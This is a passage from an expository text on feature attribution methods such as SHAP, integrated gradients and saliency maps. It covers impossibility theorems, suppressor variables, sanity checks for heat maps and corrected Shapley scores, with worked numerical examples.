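Once an analyst has chosen the features, the reference data and the value function, the axioms guarantee that exact scores sum to the difference between the prediction and the average output. Two features get equal scores if they have the same effect when added to any set of other features. Under the interventional treatment, a feature the model doesn't use scores zero, so a clearly nonzero score for such a feature suggests a software error.

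The scores for a forest of 500 trees are also the averages of the scores for its trees. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which conditional scores seem to break this rule, but only because they explain each of two models with just the feature it uses. The first model uses only $y$, which scores 22.5, and the second uses only $x$. In the sum of the two models, $y$ scores 13.25. If both features are included throughout, $y$ scores 11.25 in the first model and 2 in the second, which add up to 13.25.

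These guarantees do not extend to every SHAP method. Deep SHAP, a fast version for neural networks, applies the formula one layer at a time. Sundararajan and Najmi show that for the model $x_1x_2x_3$ at (1,1,1), with a comparison input of zeros, Deep SHAP gives scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies the first two features first. If it multiplies the last two first, the scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Both networks compute the same function, for which symmetry requires equal scores of 1/3.

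## Do attribution scores predict what happens when an input changes?

The Shapley axioms fix how scores add up within one prediction, but readers often want to know what the model would do if a feature changed. In *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, a study of complications during surgery, a positive SHAP score means that "the feature generally increases the output of the model". A doctor could easily conclude that lowering the feature would lower the predicted risk. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such conclusions can be no more reliable than random guessing.

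### Two properties and a second method that has them

The proof covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if a prediction's scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the instance and its output for a reference, which can be one input or an average over many. It is *linear* if the scores for a sum of models equal the sums of the scores for each model. Interventional SHAP scores have both properties because they satisfy the efficiency and additivity axioms.

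Integrated gradients, a method for neural networks and other models whose slopes a computer can calculate, has them too. It moves in a straight line from a comparison input $x'$ to the instance $x$ and measures at each point how steeply the output changes with feature $j$. The score is the average steepness times the distance that the feature has moved:

$$\text{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

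If the model depends on only one feature, the slopes along the path add up to the total change in the model's output, so that feature's score is $f(x) - f(x')$. Taimeskhanov and Garreau proved that every method that is complete for the comparison input $x'$ and gives zero to unused features must return this value for a one-feature model. The value depends on the model's output at only two inputs, and the impossibility proof exploits this weakness.

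### Same score, opposite directions

Suppose two models predict a patient's improvement from the dose of a drug. They give these outputs, with straight lines in between:

| Dose | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

When a patient's dose of 2 is compared with a dose of 0, the dose gets an attribution score of 2 in both models. But raising the dose to 3 raises model A's prediction to 3 and lowers model B's to 1.

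Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a hypothesis test. The user sees the scores and has to choose between two claims, such as "a slightly higher dose raises the output" and "a slightly higher dose lowers it". The user may apply any rule, including a random one. If the rule answers "raises" with probability $p$ when the score is 2, it is right with probability $p$ for model A and $1-p$ for model B. The two probabilities add up to 1, which is also what someone would get by ignoring the score and tossing a coin. In general,

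$$\min_{f\ \text{rises}} \Pr(\text{“raises”}) \;+\; \min_{f\ \text{falls}} \Pr(\text{“lowers”}) \;\le\; 1$$

The first term is the rule's lowest success rate among models whose output rises near the instance, and the second is its lowest success rate among models whose output falls there.

To extend the argument to other scores, we can choose any behaviour in a region around the instance, then change the model elsewhere until the score has the value we want. If the reference is an average over many records, this still works as long as enough of them lie outside that region. The class of possible models has to be rich enough to allow such changes, and neural networks easily meet this condition.

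The theorem also applies to finding *spurious* features, which a model uses but should ignore. A third model might output 0, 3, 0 and 3 at the four doses. Raising or lowering a dose of 2 by 1 changes the output by 3, but the score for that dose is zero, so an auditor might wrongly conclude that the model ignores the dose. A third application is *recourse*, which means finding a change that would turn a refusal into an approval.

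### Is the worst case typical?

The theorem concerns the worst case, so the scores could still work well for the models that people train. But even for a model as simple as $f(x) = x^2$, the score has the wrong sign for half of all inputs when $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The average output is then 1/3, so the score is $x^2 - 1/3$. This is negative for $x$ between 0 and 0.58, where the output rises with $x$, and positive for $x$ below −0.58, where the output falls as $x$ increases.

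Bilodeau and colleagues tested attribution methods on eight datasets and plotted each method's true positive rate against its false positive rate. The curves for SHAP and integrated gradients were often close to the diagonal line that random guessing produces. These results are better evidence than the theorem of how the methods perform in practice, although eight datasets cannot establish a general failure rate.

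### Asking the model directly

One extra run of each model, at a dose of 3, is enough to tell models A and B apart. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding which changes matter, running the model on inputs with those changes, and looking at the results. With enough runs, the user can make both kinds of error rare.

The number of runs depends on how precise the answer has to be. Suppose we want to estimate how often a random small change to a feature raises the output. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 18,500 random changes are enough to get within one percentage point with 95% confidence, and 185 are enough to get within ten. The paper that introduced LIME used 5,000 altered copies of an input for one explanation, so direct testing does not have to take more runs than the tools it would replace.

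The user has to specify the exact question. A declined loan applicant might ask what would happen if they earned 5,000 more and nothing else changed, or if they earned 5,000 more and also borrowed less. The tests also need changed inputs that could really occur, a difficulty that also affects LIME and interventional SHAP scores.

### When the scores do predict

The theorem does not apply if the model is known to be linear. The sign of a score can still mislead because it depends on the reference value. However, dividing the score by the feature's value minus its reference value gives the feature's coefficient, which predicts the effect of any change in that feature exactly.

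A similar result holds for nearly linear models. Taimeskhanov and Garreau studied methods that are complete and linear and give unused features a score of zero. They proved that, under a continuity condition, the scores of any such method equal the slopes times the distances from the reference, plus an error at most proportional to the model's greatest curvature. A user who knows that a model has very little curvature can therefore use the scores as a guide to how its output changes when an input changes. SHAP and integrated gradients don't measure curvature, so the user has to find it another way.

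For very small changes to an input, the gradient at that input correctly predicts the change in the model's output, by definition. Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not rule them out. The proof does not cover conditional SHAP either, because it can assign nonzero scores to features that the model never uses.

A score can also correctly predict the effect of setting a feature to its reference value. In the dose example, the score of 2 is how much either model's prediction would fall if the patient stopped taking the drug. Scores are less reliable for this purpose when features interact. In the model $x_1x_2x_3$ at (1,1,1), each feature scores 1/3, but setting any one of them to zero lowers the output by 1. Scores of 1 each would correctly predict the effect of setting one feature to zero, but adding them would predict a fall of 2 for setting two features to zero, when the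 output still falls by 1.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for very simple functions of this general kind, with a single group of correlated features. It contrasts this with Bilodeau and colleagues' result, which needs models with many bends. As a remedy, it proposes scoring groups of features. In the example above, a single score of 1 for all three features equals the fall in output whichever of them we set to zero.

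### Scores that have to flip

A ranking can also be right about one model and wrong about the next version of it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are collinear, meaning they carry the same information, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" appears to mean that the ranking orders every pair of features. They verified the work with 305 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

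With the form that records both monthly and yearly salary, one training run may produce a model that uses the monthly figure, and the next a model that uses the yearly one. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to reverse between those runs. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the models, and one that ties the two figures is no longer complete. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP scores over many trained models, which in this case would leave the two figures roughly tied.

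Advice about what to change can't always vary smoothly from one applicant to the next. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose value of $x$ is at most −1 or at least 1, and nobody can change $x$ by more than 1. A rejected applicant with $x$ above 0 can succeed only by raising it, and one with $x$ below 0 only by lowering it. A score whose sign always gives the right direction must be positive for the first and negative for the second. If the score varies without a jump, it must be zero at $x = 0$, even though an applicant there could succeed by moving in either direction.

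### Removing words from a language model's input

A language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Researchers have tested whether the attribution scores of tokens in a text predict what happens when those tokens are removed. The impossibility theorem for small changes doesn't rule out accurate predictions here, because removal moves a feature all the way to a reference value.

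In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) removed the 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with the highest scores and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. A larger fall means that the method was better at identifying tokens the model relied on. The table gives the average falls on LAMBADA, a collection of passages whose last word depends on clues spread across many sentences. "Gradient × input" multiplies each token's numerical representation by the slope at the instance. Integrated gradients instead averages the slopes at 20 points along its path.

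| Model | Random tokens | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 0.26 | 1.19 | 1.28 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.35 | 1.71 | 1.72 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.42 | 0.69 | 1.56 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.23 | 0.69 | 1.12 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.29 | 1.50 | 1.70 |

Integrated gradients and gradient × input both did far better than random choice, on this task and on a translation task. But the completeness of integrated gradients brought little benefit. Across the 12 combinations of model and task, integrated gradients did clearly better than gradient × input once, clearly worse six times and about the same five times. The models were small. The test also shows only that the top tokens matter as a group, so the individual scores could still be wrong.

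Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) also used a stricter test in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They removed random sets of words or sentences and checked whether the total score of the remaining parts rose and fell with the probability of the model's original answer. Gradient-based scores did worse than scores from a linear formula that they fitted to the results of actual removals, much as LIME does. Fitting that formula takes at least 32 runs of the model for every new text.

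To avoid fitting a separate formula to each text, the researchers trained a predictor on attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier token. Training took about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new text then took less than half the time of a single run. The predictor did about as well as the formulas fitted to each text, while a simple average of the attention weights did badly on one of the models. When the researchers kept only the passages with high scores, the model answered questions better. The scores predict the effect of removing text well because they were fitted to removals, so these results don't show that they would predict the effect of rewording a sentence.

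*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) tested integrated gradients inside two language models. The models judged ethical dilemmas, sometimes after a user had suggested that the person describing the dilemma was in the wrong. The researchers trained a small module to edit the models' internal signals to imitate adding or removing this suggestion. They scored each edit with integrated gradients, then cancelled edits one at a time to measure their real effects. The median rank correlation between scores and effects was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Ranking the edits by size gave 0.36 and 0.53, so the scores predicted the effects better than size did, but were far from exact. Each correlation covered only ten edits, the five with the largest scores and five chosen at random.

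### What counts as removing a word?

Deleting a word may leave a sentence unlike anything the model saw in training, and the model's output may change because the text is odd. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) compared several ways of replacing words. Tests that used natural replacement text from different generators gave consistent results for attribution methods, but tests that used cruder token replacements did not. A method can also do better or worse in such tests because of the scale of its scores or how many tokens receive one, according to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026).

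In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) average the response's probability over every token that could have stood in the same place, instead of choosing a single replacement. Each token is weighted by how likely the language model considers it. The actual token's score is the logarithm of the response's probability with that token divided by this average. The score therefore measures how changing the input affects the response, although averaging over a whole vocabulary takes a lot of computation.

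Another solution is to train the model on incomplete text from the start. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B to fill in masked tokens. A mask is therefore a familiar input meaning "no information here", and integrated gradients can use it as the reference. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

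*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) explains that a near-zero correlation between scores and effects could mean either that the scores are wrong or that the test cannot detect correct ones. To tell these apart, it takes sentences with exactly one word that expresses a positive or negative feeling and deletes that word. The direction of the change is known in advance, so a sound test should detect it.

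Users can also ask a language model which parts of a text influenced its answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) checked the replies by comparing answers with and without a passage. Before special training, the model credited the passage in 98% of cases where the passage had influenced the answer, but also in 65% of cases where it had not. After training on examples of how answers change when the input changes, models credited influential passages 86% to 92% of the time and other passages 21% to 38% of the time.

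## Does a high score show that a feature is informative?

A feature is *informative* if it has a statistical association with the true outcome. A model can depend heavily on a feature that has no such association, so a high attribution score doesn't show that a feature is informative. Removing words from a text shows which words a language model uses, but many people read attribution scores to learn about the world. A doctor may take a high score for a symptom as a sign that the symptom is related to the disease, and a biologist may use scores to choose which genes to study. Both assume that features with high scores are informative.

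### A feature that only cancels noise

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a model may need a patient's age to interpret the reading. To put invented numbers on this, let $y$ be 1 for a sick patient and −1 for a healthy one, and let $x_2$ be 1 for an older patient and −1 for a younger one. Blood pressure, measured from its average, is $x_1 = y + x_2$. The four kinds of patient are equally common:

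| Patient | Blood pressure $x_1$ | Age $x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| sick, older | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| sick, younger | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| healthy, older | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| healthy, younger | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A model that uses only blood pressure cannot tell apart the two patients with a reading of 0, so it is right for at most 75% of patients. A model that uses only age does no better than guessing. But $x_1 - x_2$ always equals $y$, so a linear model with weights 1 and −1 makes no mistakes. Age is a *suppressor variable*, meaning that it carries no information about the outcome by itself but helps the model cancel noise in another feature. Someone who took the weights as a guide to the disease would wrongly conclude that age matters as much as blood pressure and that younger patients are more likely to be ill.

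SHAP scores have the same problem. For the younger sick patient, the model's output is 1 and its average output is 0. The worths under the two treatments of missing features are:

| Known features | Interventional worth | Conditional worth |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| blood pressure | 0 | 0 |
| age | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The interventional scores are 0 for blood pressure and 1 for age, the suppressor. The conditional scores are 1/2 for both.

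The logical definition of relevance, which critics of SHAP use as their standard, cannot show whether a feature is informative, because it does not depend on the true outcome. Suppose the model diagnoses the disease whenever its output is positive. For the younger sick patient, neither a blood pressure of 0 nor an age of −1 is sufficient for the diagnosis on its own, because an older patient with blood pressure 0 is healthy, and so is a younger patient with blood pressure −2. The only abductive explanation therefore contains both features, which makes age relevant. Yu and colleagues shorten explanations by ruling out impossible inputs, but both counterexamples are real kinds of patient, so their method would not change this result.

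### Which methods credit the suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what common methods do in a more general version of this problem. The informative feature is the outcome plus noise, and the suppressor is pure noise. The two noises have correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$. The weights of the best linear classifier then satisfy

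$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

The suppressor's weight is zero only if the noises are uncorrelated, and it can be more than twice the informative feature's weight. Keeping only the features with the highest scores therefore does not reliably exclude the suppressor.

| Method | Result for the suppressor when the noises are correlated |
|---|---|
| Gradient | its weight in the model |
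| LIME | roughly proportional to its weight |
| SHAP, interventional | its weight times its value |
| SHAP, conditional | a score that also depends on the informative feature |
| Integrated gradients | nonzero unless its value equals the comparison value |
| Nearest input on the decision boundary | differs from the instance in the suppressor too |
| Permutation importance | positive |
| Linear activation pattern | zero |

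Permutation importance is the loss of accuracy when we shuffle one feature's values among the cases. In the blood pressure example, shuffling the ages lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%. Age would therefore also appear important in removal tests like the ones on language models, and a method that gave age a score of zero would look unfaithful.

The *linear activation pattern*, which Haufe and others proposed in 2014, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example, the output equals $y$, which has a covariance of 1 with blood pressure and 0 with age. The few other methods that gave the suppressor a score of zero also use the correlations in the training data, whereas most of the methods that failed use only the model.

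Experiments agree with the proofs. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports tests on artificial data with known informative features, in which SHAP, Anchors and permutation importance, among others, failed to reject the suppressors. According to the paper, the effect of suppressors on explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

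### What should count as correct?

Haufe and colleagues trace these failures to the way researchers develop explanation tools. LIME's inventors, for example, never defined which features would be the right ones to highlight, so the algorithm became the definition of importance. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to find out what users need to know, turn that into a formal problem, and then design a method. Proofs and tests on data with known answers should follow, and refinements such as robustness should come last.

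They offer one formal criterion, the *statistical association property*. A method has it if a nonzero score always means that the feature is associated with the outcome:

$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

Here $e_j$ is the score of feature $X_j$, $Y$ is the outcome, and the crossed-out symbol means "not independent of". Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient for the usual purposes of explanation. For example, a method that gave every feature a score of zero would have the property.

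The property causes problems when features interact. If the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1, and all four combinations are equally common, neither feature alone is associated with the outcome. A method with the property must give both features a score of zero, although together they determine the outcome. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that importance still lacks a clear definition for non-linear problems.

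Even in the blood pressure example, age is arguably informative. Age is a suppressor, so it becomes associated with the disease once we know the blood pressure reading. If a patient's reading is 0, age determines the diagnosis, and a doctor who has the reading would be right to ask the patient's age. But it would be a mistake to infer that age has something to do with who gets the disease.

Interpretable models have this problem too. In the example, the best linear model is unique and has only two terms, yet anyone who doesn't know how the features are related would misread its weights. If blood pressure and age were independent, the same weights would mean that age was evidence against the disease. Haufe and colleagues conclude that even a simple model can't be interpreted unambiguously without knowledge of the data behind it.

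### Reducing the false positives

The activation pattern works for linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends it to non-linear models with a method called PatternLocal. PatternLocal starts with the linear formula that a tool such as LIME fits around an instance. It then takes real training records, gives more weight to those near the instance, and calculates the formula's output for each. A feature's score is its covariance with that output divided by the output's variance, with a small adjustment for stability.

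The researchers tested the method on artificial images in which small block shapes determine the class. In some versions they smoothed the background noise, so that pixels outside the shapes became suppressors. PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, and when the shapes could move and rotate. But for moving shapes in smoothed noise, two simple edge filters, which don't use the model at all, did as well or better. The filters did well because the shapes had sharp outlines. They failed in examples from brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack clear edges.

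For each method, the researchers chose the settings whose results came closest to the known right answers, which a user with real data doesn't have. PatternLocal also needs enough training records near the instance, and the same part of the input has to mean roughly the same thing in every record. The second requirement is more realistic for standard medical scans than for holiday photos.

A suppressor's score also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Gjølbye and colleagues calculate that the score is zero in a small example, but they use the features' covariances over the whole dataset. If we weight the records with a narrow bell curve around the instance, the features are almost uncorrelated among the heavily weighted records. The scores then become nearly proportional to the model's original weights, and the suppressor's score is no longer zero.

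### Do heat maps depend on the model?

People usually view attribution scores for images as a heat map, also called a saliency map, which colours each pixel by its score. An edge filter would outline the bird in a photo without using any model, so a map that highlights the bird can look convincing even if it doesn't reflect what the model used.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of whether a method's heat maps depend on what the network has learned. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared the maps before and after. They did this layer by layer from the output downwards until nothing the network had learned was left, and also for single layers. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. This network memorised over 95% of the shuffled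 labels but could only guess on new images. A method whose maps hardly change in these tests cannot help anyone find a fault in what the model has learned.

The plain gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation, which traces gradients back through the network but sets negative ones to zero, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together, also failed.

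For integrated gradients and gradient × input, randomising the top layers changed the signs of the scores so much that the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero. But with the signs ignored, the maps still looked similar, and a viewer could make out the bird after several more layers had been randomised. Both methods multiply gradients by the input or by its difference from a comparison image. On a handwritten digit with a black background, where black is 0, every background pixel scores zero whatever the network has learned, so the shape of the digit shows through. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that many methods produced sensible-looking maps of the digit 0 for a network trained on random labels.

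### Objections to the randomisation test

The test became standard, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses it for a new type of image model. But a method can fail the test even when its output depends on the model.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the original images mostly contain a single object. Even a random network may respond most strongly to that object, which is also what a trained network should use. The two networks' saliency maps would then be similar even though the method works correctly. To separate these cases, they placed two photos side by side, one from each of two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. With Guided Backpropagation, the random network's map covered both photos, while the trained network's map covered only the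 espresso.

These examples refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. They don't show that it is useful on ordinary photos, where its map may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be so easy to pass that it can't separate good methods from bad ones.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the test to rank explanation methods. The test gives higher scores to maps that change more when the network is randomized, which favors random noise. They proved that unrelated noise gets a nearly perfect score on the test under a common measure of image similarity. Gradient maps are noisy in deep networks, which may partly explain their high scores.

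Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising the top layers leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no change above them can make the grass matter. Some networks also have connections that skip a layer, so randomising that layer may hardly affect the output. A correct map should then stay similar. When they blurred the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 photos, Guided Backpropagation was better than plain gradients at finding regions the model needed, although plain gradients had done better in the randomisation test.

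Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a pass-or-fail check of whether changing the model affects the map at all. Their point about the lower layers cannot explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed much the same when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the whole network, though Yona and Greenfeld's explanation could.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

A heat map can change when the model changes and still highlight the wrong things. In a 2019 study, Sebastian Lapuschkin and others examined a horse-recognition model with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a score back from the output to the pixels. The map highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common on the horse photos. Many people took this as proof that heat maps reveal what a model has learned.

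Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether the map would have highlighted the watermark anyway. They took 4,800 photos of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three training sets. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each. The third had no watermarks. For each set, they trained networks on five random splits of the data with five random starting points, then measured the average AUC on all three kinds of test photo:

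| Watermarks in training | Test: mostly on dogs | Test: half of each | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| none | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first row shows that those networks relied on the watermark, since they performed much worse when it was no longer informative. If heat maps show what a model has learned, the watermark should stand out most in the heat maps for these networks.

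The researchers divided the average score in the watermark's area by the average score over the whole photo. For all three kinds of network, this ratio was around 2 when the test photo had a watermark and around 1 when it did not. This held for integrated gradients, a gradient version of SHAP, two versions of LRP and an older method called Deconvolution. The presence of a watermark in the test photo explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been a clue or meaningless in training explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark's scores were highest for networks trained on photos without watermarks.

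For networks trained on the first set, a missing watermark is also a clue, because it suggests a cat. Yet the empty area got only average scores.

To find out what the scores depended on, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code, so that high numbers meant dark pixels instead of bright ones. The photos contained the same information, and new networks classified them about as well. But gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermark a smaller share than before, and less than they gave the same area without a watermark. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave it more. Scores from the first two methods seem to depend on the size of the numbers that encode the pixels, and scores from the other two on edges.

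A second experiment changed the brightness of whole photos of animals and vehicles. For every method except Deconvolution, the share of the score assigned to brightness depended mostly on how bright the test photo was, whether or not brightness had been a clue in training.

One weakness of the study is that Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every score before comparing the maps. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network, the signs of the integrated gradients scores changed most, so signed scores might have separated the three kinds of network better. The study also used one common type of network and left each method at its default settings. Still, people often look at heat maps without signs, and for them the result is a serious warning. A bright watermark on a map is very weak evidence that the model learned to use it as a clue.

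The AUC table is a more reliable way to detect the shortcut than any of the maps, so Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to run the model on changed inputs also applies here.

### Explaining the model or explaining the world

Many researchers would reply that an attribution should describe the model, not the process that produced the data. Binder and colleagues write that an explanation should "faithfully depict the function to explain". On this view, age's score in the blood pressure example is correct, because the model does subtract age. A developer who removed age as uninformative would reduce the model's accuracy from 100% to 75%. Even Gjølbye and colleagues, who want to remove suppressors from explanations, calculate covariances with the output of the local formula rather than with the true outcome, because using the true outcome would "explain the task, not the model".

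The same defence applies to part of the watermark study. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on photos that had them, so the watermark affected their outputs. A map that highlights it may therefore describe the model accurately, even though the model never learned anything about watermarks. Maps that barely differ between networks that rely on the watermark and those that have learned to cope with it are harder to defend.

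The reply is right about what we can expect a score to show. A method that uses only the model cannot distinguish a weight of −1 that cancels noise from one that counts as evidence, because the function is the same in both cases. The earlier impossibility theorems were about predicting the model's behaviour, but this limit would remain even if we knew the model's output for every input. Haufe and colleagues object that people use the scores for purposes that depend on whether a weight cancels noise or counts as evidence.

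One such purpose is checking for discrimination. A hiring model with a nonzero weight on sex may be using sex as a clue to performance, or it may be removing the effect of sex from another feature. In the blood pressure example, an auditor who looked only at the weight on age would miss that the model diagnoses the same share of older and younger patients.

People may also use a score to choose what to change. If someone edits only the younger sick patient's age in the computer, the output flips from 1 to −1, but the patient is still sick. If the patient actually grows older, blood pressure also rises from 0 to 2, the output stays at 1, and the disease remains.

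Identifying a feature's role requires testing the data as well as the model. Clark and colleagues suggest combining a model that uses many features with separate tests of each feature's association with the outcome. In the example, age has no association with the disease, but a model retrained without it is less accurate. This pattern doesn't prove that a feature is a suppressor, because the two interacting binary features described earlier would also produce it. Age, however, is correlated with blood pressure, which is informative by itself, while the two binary features are independent of each other and neither is informative alone.

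## Can Shapley scores be corrected?

The researchers who showed that SHAP can rank an irrelevant feature first do not blame Shapley's formula. They blame the value function that SHAP uses. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, keep the formula but replace the model's expected output with a yes-or-no test:

$$w_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is a sufficient set} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

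Suppose again that we learn the features of an instance one at a time, in random order. The known features are worth 0 until they guarantee the prediction, and 1 from then on. The feature that raises their worth to 1 gets the whole point for that order. A feature's corrected score is therefore the share of all orders in which it completes a sufficient set. Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik measured voting power this way in 1954, giving the point to the voter whose arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

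In the four-row model, feature 1 alone guarantees the output and feature 2 alone does not, so feature 1 completes a sufficient set in both orders. In the four-feature model at (1,1,1,1), a set is sufficient if it contains features 1, 2 and 3. Whichever of these three is added last completes the set, and each is equally likely to be last, while feature 4 never completes a sufficient set.

| Model | Feature | Relevant? | SHAP score | Corrected score |
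|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-row | 1 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Four-row | 2 | no | 1/4 | 0 |
| Four-feature | 1, 2 and 3 | yes | −23/192 each | 1/3 each |
| Four-feature | 4 | no | 11/64 | 0 |

The four-row result depends on the tolerance within which two outputs count as the same. With any tolerance below 1/2, the corrected scores are 1 and 0. With a tolerance of 1/2, the outputs 1 and 3/2 count as the same, so feature 2 also becomes sufficient and each feature scores 1/2. The tolerance in the 2024 paper is 1/2, which would give this second result under the paper's own definition. In a 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the outputs to be equal.

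### What the new scores guarantee

Létoffé and colleagues wanted a value function with three properties:

- *Compliance with relevance*: a feature scores 0 if and only if it is irrelevant.
- *Value independence*: renaming the outputs does not change the scores, as long as no other output gets the same name as the one being explained.
- *Numerical neutrality*: the scores also make sense when the outputs are not numbers, such as animal species.

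The sufficiency test has the last two because it depends only on whether the prediction stays the same. To see why it has the first, suppose adding an irrelevant feature made an insufficient set sufficient. We could then drop features from the new set until we reached an abductive explanation. That explanation would have to contain the added feature, because otherwise the original set would already have been sufficient. The feature would then be relevant, which contradicts the assumption. Conversely, a relevant feature completes an abductive explanation in at least one ordering of the features, and since adding a feature never lowers the worth of a set, no negative contribution can cancel this one.

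This guarantee makes the scores harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues proved that computing them is NP-hard even for logical circuits whose SHAP scores can be computed exactly and quickly, because the corrected scores would also reveal which features are relevant.

They also tried a compromise that takes less computation, in which the value of a set of features is the share of matching inputs that get the same prediction as the instance. A modified version of SHAP can estimate the resulting scores in about the same time as ordinary ones. The compromise corrects the scores in the four-row model, which become 1/2 and 0. But in a model with two classes, it can change only the signs of the scores. In the four-feature model, features 1, 2 and 3 now score 23/192 each and feature 4 scores −11/64, still the largest in absolute value.

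### How nuSHAP estimates the scores

*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) introduced nuSHAP, a program that estimates the corrected scores. It draws a random order of the features, adds them one by one and records which feature completes a sufficient set. It repeats this for many orders, and a feature's estimated score is the share of orders in which that feature completed the set.

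The researchers set nuSHAP so that each estimate has at least a 98.5% chance of being within 0.0015 of the true value. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1.1 million random orders would be enough. Using a solver to check whether each set is sufficient would take far too long for so many orders, so nuSHAP uses a sample of inputs and the model's predictions for them. A set counts as sufficient if every sampled input with a different prediction from the instance differs from it in at least one feature in the set.

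The error bound covers only the choice of orders, so a poor sample of inputs can still produce wrong scores. If the sample for the four-row model lacks the input (0,1), feature 2 looks sufficient and scores 1/2, although it is irrelevant. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that explanations based on a sample may not fully reflect the model. They also write that nuSHAP is "guaranteed" not to mislead, which is true only relative to the sample.

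### Does nuSHAP agree with SHAP?

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared the two programs on 11 datasets, and Létoffé and colleagues repeated the results in April 2026. The comparison covered 50 predictions per dataset, or 20 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Both programs used the same samples of inputs.

To compare two rankings, they used *rank-biased overlap*, which gives more weight to the top places. If $T_d$ and $T'_d$ are the sets of the $d$ highest-ranked features in each ranking, their settings give

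$$\text{overlap} = \sum_{d=1}^{5} \frac{1}{2^d}\cdot\frac{|T_d \cap T'_d|}{d}$$

Two random rankings of $m$ features would overlap by about $1.78/m$ on average, or 0.41 for the four features of iris. The table compares this with the measured averages. One column ranks features by their signed SHAP scores. The next ranks them by absolute value, which is a fairer comparison because corrected scores are never negative.

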